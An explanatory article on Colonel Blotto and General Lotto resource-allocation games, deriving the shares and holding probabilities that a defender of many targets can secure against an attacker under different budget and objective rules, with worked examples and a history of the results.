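# Colonel Blotto games and the defense of many targets

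## What is a Colonel Blotto game?

A Colonel Blotto game is a model of conflict in which two sides each divide limited resources among several places at once. The outcome depends on how much each side puts in each place. The French mathematician Émile Borel described the first such game in 1921. The game is named after a fictional officer who must decide how many troops to send to each of several forts. Researchers have since used the model to study election campaigns, advertising and computer security. In *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey for control engineers, Paarporn and Marden (2026) describe a factory operator with twenty-five control loops and fifteen intrusion sensors. The operator must choose which loops to watch most closely while an intruder works out which ones to attack.

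A defender who must protect many places can have more resources than the attacker and still be outmatched at the one place the attacker picks. The details of the game determine how much more the defender needs in total and how fast that amount grows with the number of places.

### The rules

The defender has X units of resources in total and the attacker has Y. The *budget ratio* is X divided by Y, so it is 1.5 when the defender has 3 units and the attacker has 2. The two sides fight over n *targets*, which are places or systems (called battlefields or fronts in older papers). For a firm guarding ten servers, n = 10.

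An allocation is a list of amounts, one for each target. For example, (2, 1) puts two units on the first target and one on the second. Amounts cannot be negative, and their sum cannot exceed the budget. In some versions resources can be divided finely, like money, and in others they come in whole units, like army divisions. The moves are simultaneous, meaning that each side chooses its allocation before seeing the other's. Both sides know both budgets, which is a strong assumption in many real conflicts.

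A *contest rule* (technically, a contest success function) determines who wins a target, or each side's chance of winning it, from the amounts the two sides place there. Under the *winner-take-all rule*, or auction rule, the side with more resources at a target wins it for certain, so 2 units always beat 1. Under the *lottery rule*, each side's probability of winning equals its share of the resources there, so 2 units beat 1 only two times in three. The winner-take-all rule also needs a way to settle ties. Paarporn and Marden give ties to one fixed player and note that other conventions leave the main results much the same, but their resources are finely divisible. The tie rule can matter a good deal when there are only a few whole units.

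The game also needs an objective, which defines what each side is trying to achieve across all the targets. A defender may want to hold as many targets as possible, or it may need to hold every one.

### Why a fixed plan fails

Suppose two sides have 90 units each and fight over three targets. If one side always places 30 on each, an opponent who knows this can leave the first target empty, put 45 on each of the others and win two out of three. The same reply works against any fixed allocation. *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (2021) describes how the opponent abandons one target and plays slightly more than the other side on all the rest. The units saved at the abandoned target provide the small margins elsewhere.

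A larger total force does not solve the problem by itself. Squintani's *Problem Set 2*, for a game theory course at the University of Warwick, includes an exercise small enough to solve by hand. A general with three divisions defends two mountain passes against a general with two divisions. The defender wins at a pass if it has at least as many divisions there as the attacker, and it must win at both passes to keep its territory. The table gives the outcome for every pair of allocations.

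| Defender's allocation | Attacker plays (2, 0) | Attacker plays (1, 1) | Attacker plays (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | holds | loses | loses |
| (2, 1) | holds | holds | loses |
| (1, 2) | loses | holds | holds |
| (0, 3) | loses | loses | holds |

Every row contains at least one loss. Whichever allocation the defender chooses, an attacker who learns or guesses it will get through, even though the defender has 50% more divisions.

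The defender can toss a fair coin and play (2, 1) on heads and (1, 2) on tails. If the attacker sends both divisions to one pass, it meets one division half the time and wins, and meets two the other half and fails. If it sends one division to each pass, it always fails. The defender's *holding probability*, the chance that it achieves its objective, is therefore at least one half whatever the attacker does. A plan like this, which picks an allocation at random according to chosen probabilities, is a *mixed strategy*.

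The defender cannot improve on one half if the attacker also plays well. Suppose the attacker tosses its own coin to choose between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each row of the table has exactly one "holds" in those two columns, so every defender allocation, and every mixture of them, holds half the time. The two coin tosses form an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own.

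One half is also the *value* of this game, in the sense of a guarantee. The defender can secure at least that much without any theory of what the attacker will do, and the attacker can hold the defender down to the same figure. Write U(s, t) for the holding probability when the defender plays mixed strategy s and the attacker plays t. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then states that

max over s of [min over t of U(s, t)] = min over t of [max over s of U(s, t)].

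On the left, the defender picks the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. On the right, the attacker picks the strategy that minimizes the defender's best possible payoff. The two numbers are equal, so the game has a single value.

The optimal strategies need not be unique. A defender that plays each of its four allocations with probability one quarter also holds half the time against every attack. The attacker has less freedom, because if it ever plays (1, 1), the defender has a reply that holds more than half the time. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 5* (2010) show the same pattern in a similar game, where police guard arsenals against guerrillas. The value is again one half, and the guerrillas send their whole force to one arsenal. The slides link this to the rule that ties favor the defender, which means that one guerrilla who meets one guard achieves nothing.

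The attacker's coin toss is the smallest case of a *guerrilla strategy*, which leaves many targets alone and puts force on a few chosen at random. The defender's (2, 1) is an example of *complete coverage*, which puts some resources on every target. The pass with one division can still fall, since one division cannot stop two.

With a fourth division, the defender can play (2, 2), matching the attacker's whole force at each pass, and is certain to hold without randomizing. The extra division raises the budget ratio from 1.5 to 2 and the probability of holding from one half to one. This result depends on ties going to the defender. If they went to the attacker, the defender would need three divisions at each pass, six in all, to be certain of holding.

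Whole-unit games always have an equilibrium, because each side has finitely many allocations to choose from. Games with divisible resources sometimes have none. Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, considers two lobbyists with equal budgets who bid for three voters, where one lobbyist needs the first voter and at least one of the other two. Each wants to spend almost, but not quite, all of their budget on the first voter, and whatever amount one holds back, the other has reason to hold back less. Young proves that this game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

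### Counting targets or needing all of them

If the defender at the two passes plays (2, 1) and the attacker plays (0, 2), the defender keeps the first pass and loses the second. Whether that is tolerable depends on the objective.

Under the *counting objective*, each side tries to win as many targets, or as much total target value, as it can. In this case the defender holds one pass out of two, which is a draw. If target c has value v_c, and the defender places x_c there and the attacker places y_c, the defender's score is the sum of v_c over all targets where x_c is at least y_c. A chain of shops competing with a rival town by town has roughly this objective, because a bad result in one town doesn't affect its takings in the others.

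Under the *weakest-link objective* the defender succeeds only if it holds every target. Its score is 1 if x_c is at least y_c at every target and 0 otherwise, so individual targets have no separate value, and losing one pass is as bad as losing both. The attacker's matching *best-shot* objective is to take at least one target. Paarporn and Marden give the example of a computer network in which a single exploited vulnerability compromises the entire system.

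Borel's example, as Young recounts it, was a problem of defending three points against an aggressor with the same number of forces. The aggressor could aim to capture as many points as possible on average, or to capture a majority. With three points and equal forces, the two aims are equivalent because, ties aside, each side ends up with either one point or two. With other numbers of points, or unequal forces, the aims differ, and Young found that games about winning a majority behave quite differently from games about the count. Winning a majority is still less demanding than the weakest-link objective, since the defender can give up some targets.

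### Hard budgets and average budgets

The generals at the passes have a *hard budget*, a limit that every allocation must respect. A general with two divisions can never send three. In a *General Lotto game*, only the average allocation must stay within the budget, so some allocations may exceed it as long as others fall short. An attacker with an average budget of 2 may send 3 units with probability two thirds and none with probability one third, since 3 × 2/3 = 2.

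The defense (2, 2) never fails against a hard budget of 2, but against an average budget of 2, the attacker just described breaks through two times out of three by sending all three units to one pass. The number of guards on duty tonight is a hard budget. Money that an attacker can save over many months and spend in one burst is closer to an average budget, though a real attacker has a limit on how much it can spend at once, which the General Lotto game does not impose.

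Theorists adopted average budgets mainly because they make the mathematics easier. Under a hard budget, a unit more at one target means a unit less somewhere else in every draw, so a solution must specify a joint probability distribution over all n amounts. Paarporn and Marden explain that when only the average total matters, the analyst can treat the distribution at each target separately, and the budget links the targets only through their averages.

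### From Borel to General Lotto

Borel introduced the game in 1921 without a general solution. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) quotes Borel ranking it among the simplest games "for which the manners of playing form a doubly infinite continuum". The continuum is doubly infinite because, with three targets and a fixed total, a player freely chooses two amounts, and these determine the third. Borel and Jean Ville solved the case of three equal targets and equal budgets in 1938.

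The colonel arrived separately. Paarporn and Marden credit the name to a RAND memorandum of 1950, but it is older. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, traced it to a puzzle that Hubert Phillips published under the pen name "Caliban" in *The Week-End Problems Book* of 1933. Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses, which three hostile units occupy in an unknown arrangement. The statistician John Tukey then used the name in a journal in 1949. (Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, dates the puzzle to 1924, though the references to Washburn's own earlier *Blotto Politics* give 1933.)

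In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum written for the US Air Force, Gross and Wagner (1950) solved every game with two targets. For equal forces, they also solved games with three targets of any value and games with any number of equally valuable targets. In their solution for three equally valuable targets, Blotto draws a triangle with one side for each target, inscribes a circle in it and raises a hemisphere over the circle. He picks a point uniformly at random on the hemisphere's surface and projects it straight down onto the triangle. He then divides his force in proportion to the projected point's distances from the three sides.

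The amount he sends to any one hill is then equally likely to be anything from zero to two thirds of his force. Up to that two-thirds limit, each extra soldier an opponent sends to a hill raises the chance of winning it by the same amount, and this amount is the same at every hill. So no division of the opponent's force does better than an even result against this plan.

Military analysts stayed interested in the game through the 1950s and 1960s, but for more than fifty years the most advanced solution for unequal forces was the one for two targets. In 2006, the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equal targets. His Purdue University dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game with applications*, separated the question of how much to risk at each target from that of how to combine those amounts within one budget.

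*Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) traces the history of the average budget. E. M. L. Beale and G. P. M. Heselden used it in 1962 to approximate Blotto games. Roger Myerson defined the average-budget game in its own right in 1993, in work on electoral systems. Sergiu Hart named it General Lotto in 2008 while solving the whole-unit Blotto game for equal forces and some nearly equal ones. Dziubiński extended Hart's solutions to many unequal cases, but did not solve a middle range where the weaker side's entire force is roughly one to two times what the stronger side can place on each target if it spreads its force evenly.

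## How much can a weaker attacker win when every target counts separately?

An attacker with 60% of the defender's resources can expect to win 30% of the total value, and an attacker with a tenth of them can expect 5%. In general the weaker side's share is half the ratio of its budget to the stronger side's. This holds under the counting objective and the winner-take-all rule when budgets bind only on average, as in the General Lotto game. For a defender at least as strong as the attacker (X ≥ Y):

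defender's share = 1 − Y/(2X)

attacker's share = Y/(2X)

If the defender is the weaker side, the roles swap and it holds a share of X/(2Y). Paarporn and Marden point out that the formula doesn't depend on the number of targets or how value is divided among them. Hard budgets give the same shares unless the attacker is very weak.

### Deriving the shares

When n targets have equal value, the defender needs a plan that leaves the attacker no especially good target to strike or size of force to send. It can do this by drawing its force at each target uniformly at random between zero and some limit L. An attacker who sends y units to a target, up to L, then wins it with probability y/L. At every target, each unit up to L adds 1/L to the attacker's chance of winning, and units above L add nothing.

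A uniform draw between 0 and L averages L/2, and the defender's X units average X/n per target, so L = 2X/n. The attacker therefore wins at most Y/L = nY/(2X) targets on average, or a fraction Y/(2X) of the n targets, however it divides its Y units.

The attacker now needs a plan that guarantees this much against any defense. It has an average force of only Y/n per target, too little to copy the defender's plan, so it sends nothing to a given target with probability 1 − Y/X and otherwise draws its force uniformly from the defender's range, 0 to 2X/n. Its average force at a target is then (Y/X) × (X/n) = Y/n, which matches the force it has available.

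Against this plan, a defender who puts x units on a target wins it with probability

(1 − Y/X) + (Y/X) × (x/L).

The first term is the chance that the attacker stays away, and the second is the chance that it attacks with less than x. Summing both terms over n targets, with X units in total, shows that the defender wins at most n(1 − Y/X) + Y/L targets. Since Y/L = nY/(2X), this bound equals n(1 − Y/(2X)), which is a share of 1 − Y/(2X) of the targets.

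The attacker can get at most Y/(2X) against the defender's plan, and the defender can get at most 1 − Y/(2X) against the attacker's. These limits add up to one, so each side is already getting the most it can. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) uses the same argument as the first step towards solving the game with hard budgets.

The result is easier to remember as the product of two fractions. The attacker sends forces to a fraction Y/X of the targets, and it wins half of those on average because both sides draw their force levels there from the same range.

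The attacker uses a guerrilla strategy. The defender covers every target, in amounts that vary from draw to draw. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) calls this "stochastic complete coverage".

### An example with 200 units against 120

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) gave one player 200 units and the other 120 to divide among 8 equal targets. Here we treat the player with 200 units as the defender. The students in the experiment won shares close to those the theory predicts.

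The limit is 2 × 200/8 = 50. The defender draws an allocation between 0 and 50 for each target and averages 25. The attacker leaves a target empty with probability 1 − 120/200 = 0.4 and otherwise draws an allocation between 0 and 50, so it averages 0.6 × 25 = 15 per target. It allocates resources to 4.8 targets on average and wins half of them, or 2.4 out of 8, so its share is 0.3 and the defender's is 0.7.

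If the defender always puts 25 units on every target, the attacker could win four targets by sending 26 units to each. Randomizing the allocation cuts the defender's expected loss from 4 targets to 2.4.

The attacker gives up 40% of the targets without a fight so that it can send up to 50 units to each of the others. If it instead attacked every target with a force drawn uniformly from 0 to 30 units, which also averages 15, a defender with 25 units on every target would win five times out of six and keep 6.7 targets rather than 5.6. Leaving some targets alone lowers the value of each defending unit from 1/30 of a target to 0.6/50, or about 1/83.

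Against the defender's optimal plan, the attacker would win the same 2.4 targets on average by sending 15 units to each one, since the chance of winning each target would be 15/50, or 0.3. But a defender who noticed this could put 16 units on every target and lose none.

### The number of targets drops out

To hold losses to a share s of the total value, the defender needs 1/(2s) times the attacker's budget, so halving the loss requires doubling the defender's budget. Limiting losses to 10% takes 5 times the attacker's budget, 5% takes 10 times, and 1% takes 50 times.

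The share of the total value that each side wins does not depend on the number of targets. If the defender has ten times the attacker's budget, the attacker attacks one target in ten. On average, it attacks two of 20 targets and wins one, or attacks 200 of 2,000 and wins 100. The defender keeps 95% of the total value in both cases.

Adding targets spreads both sides' forces more thinly. If the number of targets grows a hundredfold and both budgets stay fixed, each side's typical force at a contested target falls to a hundredth of what it was, so the odds there stay the same. If every new target is worth as much as the old ones, the defender's loss grows in proportion to the total value it has to protect.

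The formula can also help a defender decide how much to spend when unspent resources have value, which they have not had so far. Kovenock and Roberson's survey includes a version by Roberson and Kvasov in which each side keeps whatever it does not use. Suppose there are 40 targets worth 250 each, 10,000 in total, and the attacker has 50 units. If the defender spends X, it expects to lose 10,000 × 50/(2X). This loss plus the spending is smallest at X = √(10,000 × 50/2) = 500. The defender then has 10 times the attacker's resources and expects to hold 95% of the value and lose 500, the same amount it spends. It would spend no more than that even if it had 5,000 units.

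If the attacker's budget rises to 200, the defender's best level of spending only doubles, to 1,000. The ratio of the defender's budget to the attacker's falls to 5, and the expected loss rises to 10% of the value. A defender with other uses for its money should therefore let this ratio fall as the attacker's budget grows.

### Hard budgets and very weak attackers

In the General Lotto game, an attacker facing 200 units on 8 targets sometimes sends close to 50 units to a single target, which an attacker with a hard budget of 40 cannot do. The two games therefore have different solutions when the attacker's whole budget is below the limit 2X/n, or equivalently when the budget ratio exceeds n/2.

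Roberson's theorem of 2006 gives the value under hard budgets for three or more equal targets. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, set out all its cases. Write r for the budget ratio X/Y, with the defender at least as strong as the attacker and ties going to the defender. The average number of targets the attacker wins is then:

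- n/(2r) when r is between 1 and n/2, the same as in the General Lotto game
- 2 − 2r/n when r is between n/2 and n − 1
- (2/n) × (1 − 1/m) when r is strictly between n − 1 and n, where m is 1/(r − n + 1) rounded up to a whole number
- zero when r is n or more.

The table applies these formulas to a defender with 200 units and 8 targets.

| Attacker's units | Budget ratio | Targets won, hard budgets | Targets won, average budgets |
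|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.67 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 6.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 7.41 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 26 | 7.69 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 8.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

One optimal strategy for an attacker with 40 units is to pick two targets at random and split its force between them at a random point. The defender puts 40 units on a given target with probability one quarter, which makes that target safe, and otherwise puts a random amount between 0 and 40 there. The attacker wins half of its contests at targets that are not safe, so it wins 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75 targets on average. In *Errata*, Roberson (2010) withdrew an earlier claim that the stronger side has only one optimal distribution in this range, but the value of the game did not change.

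When the attacker has fewer than about 28.6 units, its average winnings rise in steps as its force grows. Against an attacker with 26 units, the defender can put 26 on seven of the targets and the remaining 18 on the eighth, which it chooses at random. The attacker can then do no better than send everything to one target, which has a one in eight chance of being the weak one. Having 26.5 units does not help, because the defender can match that at seven targets and still put 14.5 on the eighth, and the attacker cannot beat 14.5 at two targets at once. Once the attacker has more than 26⅔ units, it can send more than the weak target holds to two targets at once, and its average winnings jump from 1/8 of a target to 1/6.

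At 25 units the attacker wins nothing, because the defender can match the attacker's entire force at every target. To be certain of losing nothing, the defender needs a budget ratio equal to the number of targets, so 20 for 20 targets and 2,000 for 2,000 targets. To hold 95% of the value, it needs a ratio of 10 in both cases. With fewer than 20 targets, hard budgets make holding 95% easier, and a ratio of 7.5 is enough for 10 targets.

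Paarporn and Marden consider the General Lotto value an accurate approximation for about ten or more targets. The formulas above support this for most purposes, since the two games never differ by more than half a target, which matters little to a defender with 2,000 of them. But when a weak attacker faces ten targets at a budget ratio of 10, the General Lotto game gives it 5% of the value, while the Colonel Blotto game gives it nothing.

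An attacker in that position has a reason to add targets. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, studied a game in which both sides can add targets before they allocate their forces. The weaker side adds targets when the gap in resources is large enough, and the stronger side never does. In the example above, an attacker with 25 units wins nothing on 8 targets. If it can open up 8 more equal ones and the defender still has 200 units, the budget ratio of 8 equals n/2 and the attacker wins one target on average. So the number of targets affects the attacker's expected share until there are enough of them for the attacker to exploit.

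### Drawing allocations that add up to the budget

The General Lotto solution treats each target separately, but a player with a hard budget must also keep the total within it. If the defender drew eight independent numbers between 0 and 50, the total would average 200 but exceed 200 half the time.

The defender's total must be exactly 200 in every draw, because it averages 200 and never exceeds 200. The amount at each target, looked at alone, must still be uniform between 0 and 50. How the defender links the amounts across targets does not affect the expected number of targets won, which depends only on the separate distributions.

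With 8 targets, the defender has an easy solution, which is to group them into four pairs. For each pair it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 50, then puts u on one target and 50 − u on the other. Each pair receives exactly 50 units, and each target's amount is uniformly distributed.

The attacker's 120 units are harder to arrange. When it attacks a target, it sends 25 units on average, so four attacks use 100 on average and five use 125. No fixed number of attacks averages 120. Bichler and Ghosh's method deals with this in three stages:

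1. The attacker starts with a probability of 0.6 of attacking each target. It takes two targets at a time and randomly shifts probability from one to the other, without favoring either, until at most one probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. In this case it ends with four targets it will certainly attack, one it will attack with probability 0.8 and three it will leave alone. The average total is still 4 × 25 + 0.8 × 25 = 120.
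2. It combines the four certain attacks into two pairs. It will draw one amount between 0 and 100 for each pair and divide it equally, so each target in the pair receives a uniform amount between 0 and 50.
3. Only three amounts are left to coordinate: one for each pair and one for the uncertain target. The attacker draws all three together from a suitable set of line segments on which they always add up to 120.

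Over many draws, every target still stays empty 40% of the time and otherwise receives a uniform amount. The method works for any number of targets, because the second stage leaves at most four amounts to coordinate. For equal targets, such an arrangement exists exactly when the weaker side has at least 2/n of the stronger side's budget, the same range in which the two games have the same value. If the attacker has less than that, the General Lotto distributions can't be used however the targets are linked, and the players need different ones.

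### Indivisible units

The mathematics is less complete when forces come in whole units, as guards and inspection teams do. Hart's *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (2008) solved the games with equal forces by treating an allocation as a collection of piles assigned to targets at random, so that only the frequency of each pile size matters. If a player can produce an optimal General Lotto distribution from piles that always add up to its budget, it also has an optimal Blotto strategy.

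Dziubiński used the same idea for unequal forces, building strategies for many targets from strategies for groups of two to five. This method does not solve every game. For many of the remaining games, Dziubiński solved a version of the General Lotto game with extra restrictions.

The known solutions for whole units still leave a gap. For example, if the stronger side has 200 units and there are 8 targets, there is no general formula for a weaker side with 26 to 47 units, even though Roberson's theorem covers the corresponding range for divisible resources. There are solutions for 48 units or more. With 24 or fewer, the weaker side wins nothing, since the stronger side can put 25 on every target. With exactly 25, the weaker side can force a tie at one target, which counts as neither a win nor a loss in this version of the game, and Dziubiński solved that case too. Solutions are also missing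 for six small games with three targets, the smallest being 7 units against 5.

A computer can solve a particular game even without a formula. In the game of 7 against 5, one side has 36 possible allocations and the other has 21, so the whole table of outcomes is small. Larger games need better methods, because a player with 120 whole units and 8 targets has about 89 billion possible allocations.

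*Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2025) reviews how computer scientists overcame this problem. Ahmadinejad and colleagues published the first method whose running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of units and targets, but it relied on the slow ellipsoid method. Behnezhad and colleagues then represented each allocation as a path through a network with one layer per target, and each mixed strategy as a flow through that network. This reduced the problem to a linear program small enough to solve in practice.

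Bichler and Ghosh show that cutting divisible resources into small units and using one of these methods can fail, however small the units are. In their example with two targets, both sides play an exact equilibrium of the game in small units, yet one side could gain a twelfth of the total value by choosing an amount between two permitted ones. This is because any increase above the opponent's usual amount turns ties into wins. Their algorithm avoids the problem and finds approximate equilibria for divisible resources with any two budgets and any target values, as long as each target is worth the same to both sides.

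All these methods require one side's gain to be the other side's loss. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, proved that without this condition, finding even an approximate equilibrium can be as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Two players and two targets are enough. Under the winner-take-all rule, the same difficulty arises with five players who value the targets differently and share a target's value when they tie.

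## How large an advantage is needed when losing one target loses everything?

A defender that must hold every target needs an advantage that grows in proportion to the number of targets. If each side has to meet its budget only on average, a defender of n targets needs n times the attacker's resources for an even chance of holding them all, and 10n times for a 95% chance. With 100 targets, a 95% chance takes 1,000 times the attacker's resources. Under the counting objective, where losing a target forfeits only that target's value, a defender with 10 times the attacker's resources keeps 95% of the total value however many targets there are.

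Paarporn and Marden give the holding probability for the General Lotto game under the winner-take-all rule:

holding probability = X/(2nY) when X is below nY

holding probability = 1 − nY/(2X) when X is nY or more

These are the formulas for the defender's share under the counting objective, with nY in place of Y, so the defender does as well as it would under that objective if the attacker's budget were n times as large. To hold every target with probability h, where h is at least one half, the defender needs n/(2(1 − h)) times the attacker's budget.

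| Targets | Ratio for 50% | Ratio for 90% | Ratio for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A defender with 100 times the attacker's budget has a 95% chance of holding every target if there are 10, 75% if there are 50, 50% if there are 100, 25% if there are 200 and 5% if there are 1,000.

### Why the attacker's budget counts n times

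The attacker needs to get through at only one target, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender needs n units to add one unit of defense at each of the n targets, while the attacker needs only one unit to strengthen its attack by the same amount.

*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) describes strategies that show how this difference in the forces each side needs leads to the formula. Suppose the defender has an average of 100 units for 10 targets and the attacker has an average of 6. The defender draws one number uniformly between 0 and 20 and puts that many units on every target, which averages 10 per target and 100 in total. The attacker does nothing with probability 0.4. Otherwise it picks one target at random and attacks it with a force drawn uniformly between 0 and 20, so it uses 0.6 × 10 = 6 units on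 average.

The attacker strikes 60% of the time and exceeds the defender's level in half of those cases. The defender therefore holds every target with probability 0.7, which matches 1 − 60/200.

The attacker gains nothing by striking more than one target. Suppose it sends 8 units to one target and 5 to another. The 5 units get through only when the defender's level is below 5, and in that case the 8 units get through too. Only the largest force affects the chance of a breach, and each unit in it, up to 20, adds 1/20 to that chance. An attacker that sends 6 units on average can therefore achieve a breach at most 30% of the time.

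The defender cannot improve on 0.7 either. Each target is attacked with probability 0.06, and each unit of defense there, up to 20, adds 1/20 to the chance of stopping the attack. A unit therefore adds at most 0.003 to the probability of holding every target, wherever the defender puts it, and 100 units add at most 0.3 to the 0.4 chance that no attack comes.

A defender could also draw a separate level for each target from the same range. The guarantee of 0.7 would still hold, because the chance of at least one breach is never more than the sum of the chances at the targets under attack. An advantage of using the same level everywhere is that the attacker has no reason to attack more than one target.

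A defender with less than nY can't defend its targets all the time. With 30 units instead of 100, it leaves all ten targets undefended half the time and otherwise gives each the same randomly drawn level of defense, between 0 and 12. The attacker always strikes one random target, with a force drawn from the same range, and the defender keeps all ten targets with probability 0.25. Defending only five would be useless against an opponent who might strike any of the ten, so the defender protects all of them equally or none.

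Complete coverage and the guerrilla strategy are both more extreme here than under the counting objective. The attacker never goes after more than one target, however many there are.

### Hard budgets

Under a hard budget, a defender that puts the same amount on every target can put at most X/n on each, so it can't randomize that amount without leaving some of its budget unused. When the defender's budget is n times the attacker's, X/n equals the attacker's whole force, and the defender is certain to hold every target. If the budgets only have to be met on average, the same ratio gives the defender only an even chance.

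When the defender has less than nY, the attacker can choose one target at random and send everything there. The defender can place Y units on at most floor(X/Y) targets (X/Y rounded down to a whole number), so the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − floor(X/Y)/n. With 100 targets and a budget ratio of 60.5, that is at least 40%. The attacker may be able to do better by splitting its force.

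Gross and Wagner give exact values for two targets. They score the game by the number of targets won. With only two targets, the stronger side, here the defender, always wins at least one, apart from ties, so its score depends only on how often it wins both. Let m be the number of whole times that the defender's surplus, X − Y, fits into its budget X. When the two targets have equal value, the defender wins both with probability 1/m in Gross and Wagner's solution.

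| Budget ratio | m | Holding probability, hard budgets | Holding probability, average budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2 | 1 | 1 | above 0.50 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 1.33 to 1.5 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
| 1.25 to 1.33 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.31 to 0.33 |

Gross and Wagner treat a tie as a draw. If ties go to the defender instead, a ratio exactly on a boundary belongs to the band that is better for the defender, so a ratio of 2 makes the defender certain to win and a ratio of 1.5 gives a one-half chance. That one-half chance agrees with the result of the mountain-pass game, in which three divisions defend against two.

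The defender's coin toss at the passes works whenever the defender has 1.5 to 2 times the attacker's force. As *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count* explains, this is enough to match the attacker's whole force at one target and put at least half that force on the other.

At lower ratios, the defender can no longer do this and both sides need more options. Take 70 units against 50, a ratio of 1.4. The surplus is 20, which fits into 70 three times, so m = 3. One optimal defense chooses among (15, 55), (35, 35) and (55, 15) with equal probability. The attacker chooses among (0, 50), (25, 25) and (50, 0), again with equal probability. Each defense stops exactly one of these attacks:

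| Defense | Attack (0, 50) | Attack (25, 25) | Attack (50, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 55) | holds | loses | loses |
| (35, 35) | loses | holds | loses |
| (55, 15) | loses | loses | holds |

If the attacker always sends all 50 units to a random target, a defender who expects this can limit the attacker's chance of success to one half. The attacker can guarantee a two-thirds chance by sometimes splitting its force evenly.

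For more than two targets, Roberson's solution of the counting game gives part of the answer. When the defender's budget is between n − 1 and n times the attacker's, the attacker can never take two targets from a defender that puts no more than the attacker's whole budget on any one of them. The average number of targets the attacker wins is therefore also its chance of winning one. A defender with 200 units and 8 targets holds every target with probability 7/8 against 26 units and 5/6 against 27.

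Exact values are harder to find at lower ratios, but the counting game still gives a guarantee, because the chance of losing at least one target is never greater than the average number lost. For a ratio r between n/2 and n − 1, Roberson's defense keeps the average loss to 2 − 2r/n targets, so it holds every target with probability at least 2r/n − 1. This bound and the attack on one random target together give the ratios a defender needs under hard budgets. Where the table shows a range, the exact requirement lies within it.

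| Targets | Ratio for 50% | Ratio for 90% | Ratio for 95% | Ratio for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 to 7.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 to 75 | 90 to 95 | 95 to 97.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 500 to 750 | 900 to 950 | 950 to 975 | 1,000 |

The advantage the defender needs is still proportional to the number of targets. But for a 95% chance of holding them all, it needs only about a tenth of what it would need with average budgets, and with a few percent more it is certain to hold them.

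### Saving up for a surge

Most of this gap comes from the attacker's ability to save. Suppose a defender has 1,000 units for 100 targets and an attacker has 1 unit. With hard budgets, the defender could hold every target with a tenth of its force. With average budgets, the attacker can do nothing nine times out of ten and otherwise attack one target with a force that averages 10 units and can reach 20. Half of these attacks succeed, so the defender loses 5% of the time.

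The defender can also save up, but it gains much less from doing so. It has to cover all 100 targets, so it needs 1,000 units to add 10 units of defense to each one on a single occasion, while the attacker needs only 10 units to make its attack 10 units stronger.

A real attacker can save up only a limited force. If it can never send more than three times its average force at once, a defender with a ratio of 3n can match its largest possible attack at every target and is certain to hold them all. For 100 targets, that is a ratio of 300, compared with the 1,000 needed for a 95% chance against an attacker with no such limit. The largest force the attacker can send at once may therefore matter as much as its average resources.

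Average budgets can also help a weak defender. With two targets and equal hard budgets, the attacker can nearly always break through. With equal average budgets, the defender holds both targets a quarter of the time, because it can sometimes leave both undefended and at other times defend both strongly. In the two-target game, average budgets are better for the defender at most ratios below 1.5 and worse above that.

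All these probabilities are for a single round. A defender that faces a 5% risk of a breach every week has about a 7% chance of getting through a year without one, if the weeks are independent.

### When force costs money

Many defenders don't have a fixed budget and can buy more protection if it is worth the price. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, study a game in which both sides buy as much force as they want. Each unit costs 1, and both sides pay for their force whether they win or lose. The attacker gains v_A if it takes at least one target, and the defender gains v_D if it holds them all. If one side pays more per unit, rescaling its value gives an equivalent game with equal costs.

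Kovenock and Roberson define the defender's relative strength as

α = v_D/(v_A × exposure).

*Exposure* measures the number of ways to bring the system down. When all n targets must hold, it is n. The defender is strong if α is at least 1, which means the system is worth at least n times as much to the defender as a breach is to the attacker.

A strong defender again draws one level at random, now between 0 and v_A, and applies it to every target. A higher level would be wasted because no attacker would commit more than v_A to win a prize worth v_A. Each unit of attacking force adds 1/v_A to the chance of winning v_A, so it raises the attacker's expected winnings by one unit, which only offsets the force used. The attacker therefore breaks even at every level of force up to v_A and is indifferent between attacking and staying out.

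The attacker stays out with probability 1 − 1/α. Otherwise it picks one target at random and sends a force drawn uniformly between 0 and v_A. It wins half of these contests, since both sides draw from the same range. Its overall chance of success is therefore

(1/α) × 1/2 = n·v_A/(2·v_D).

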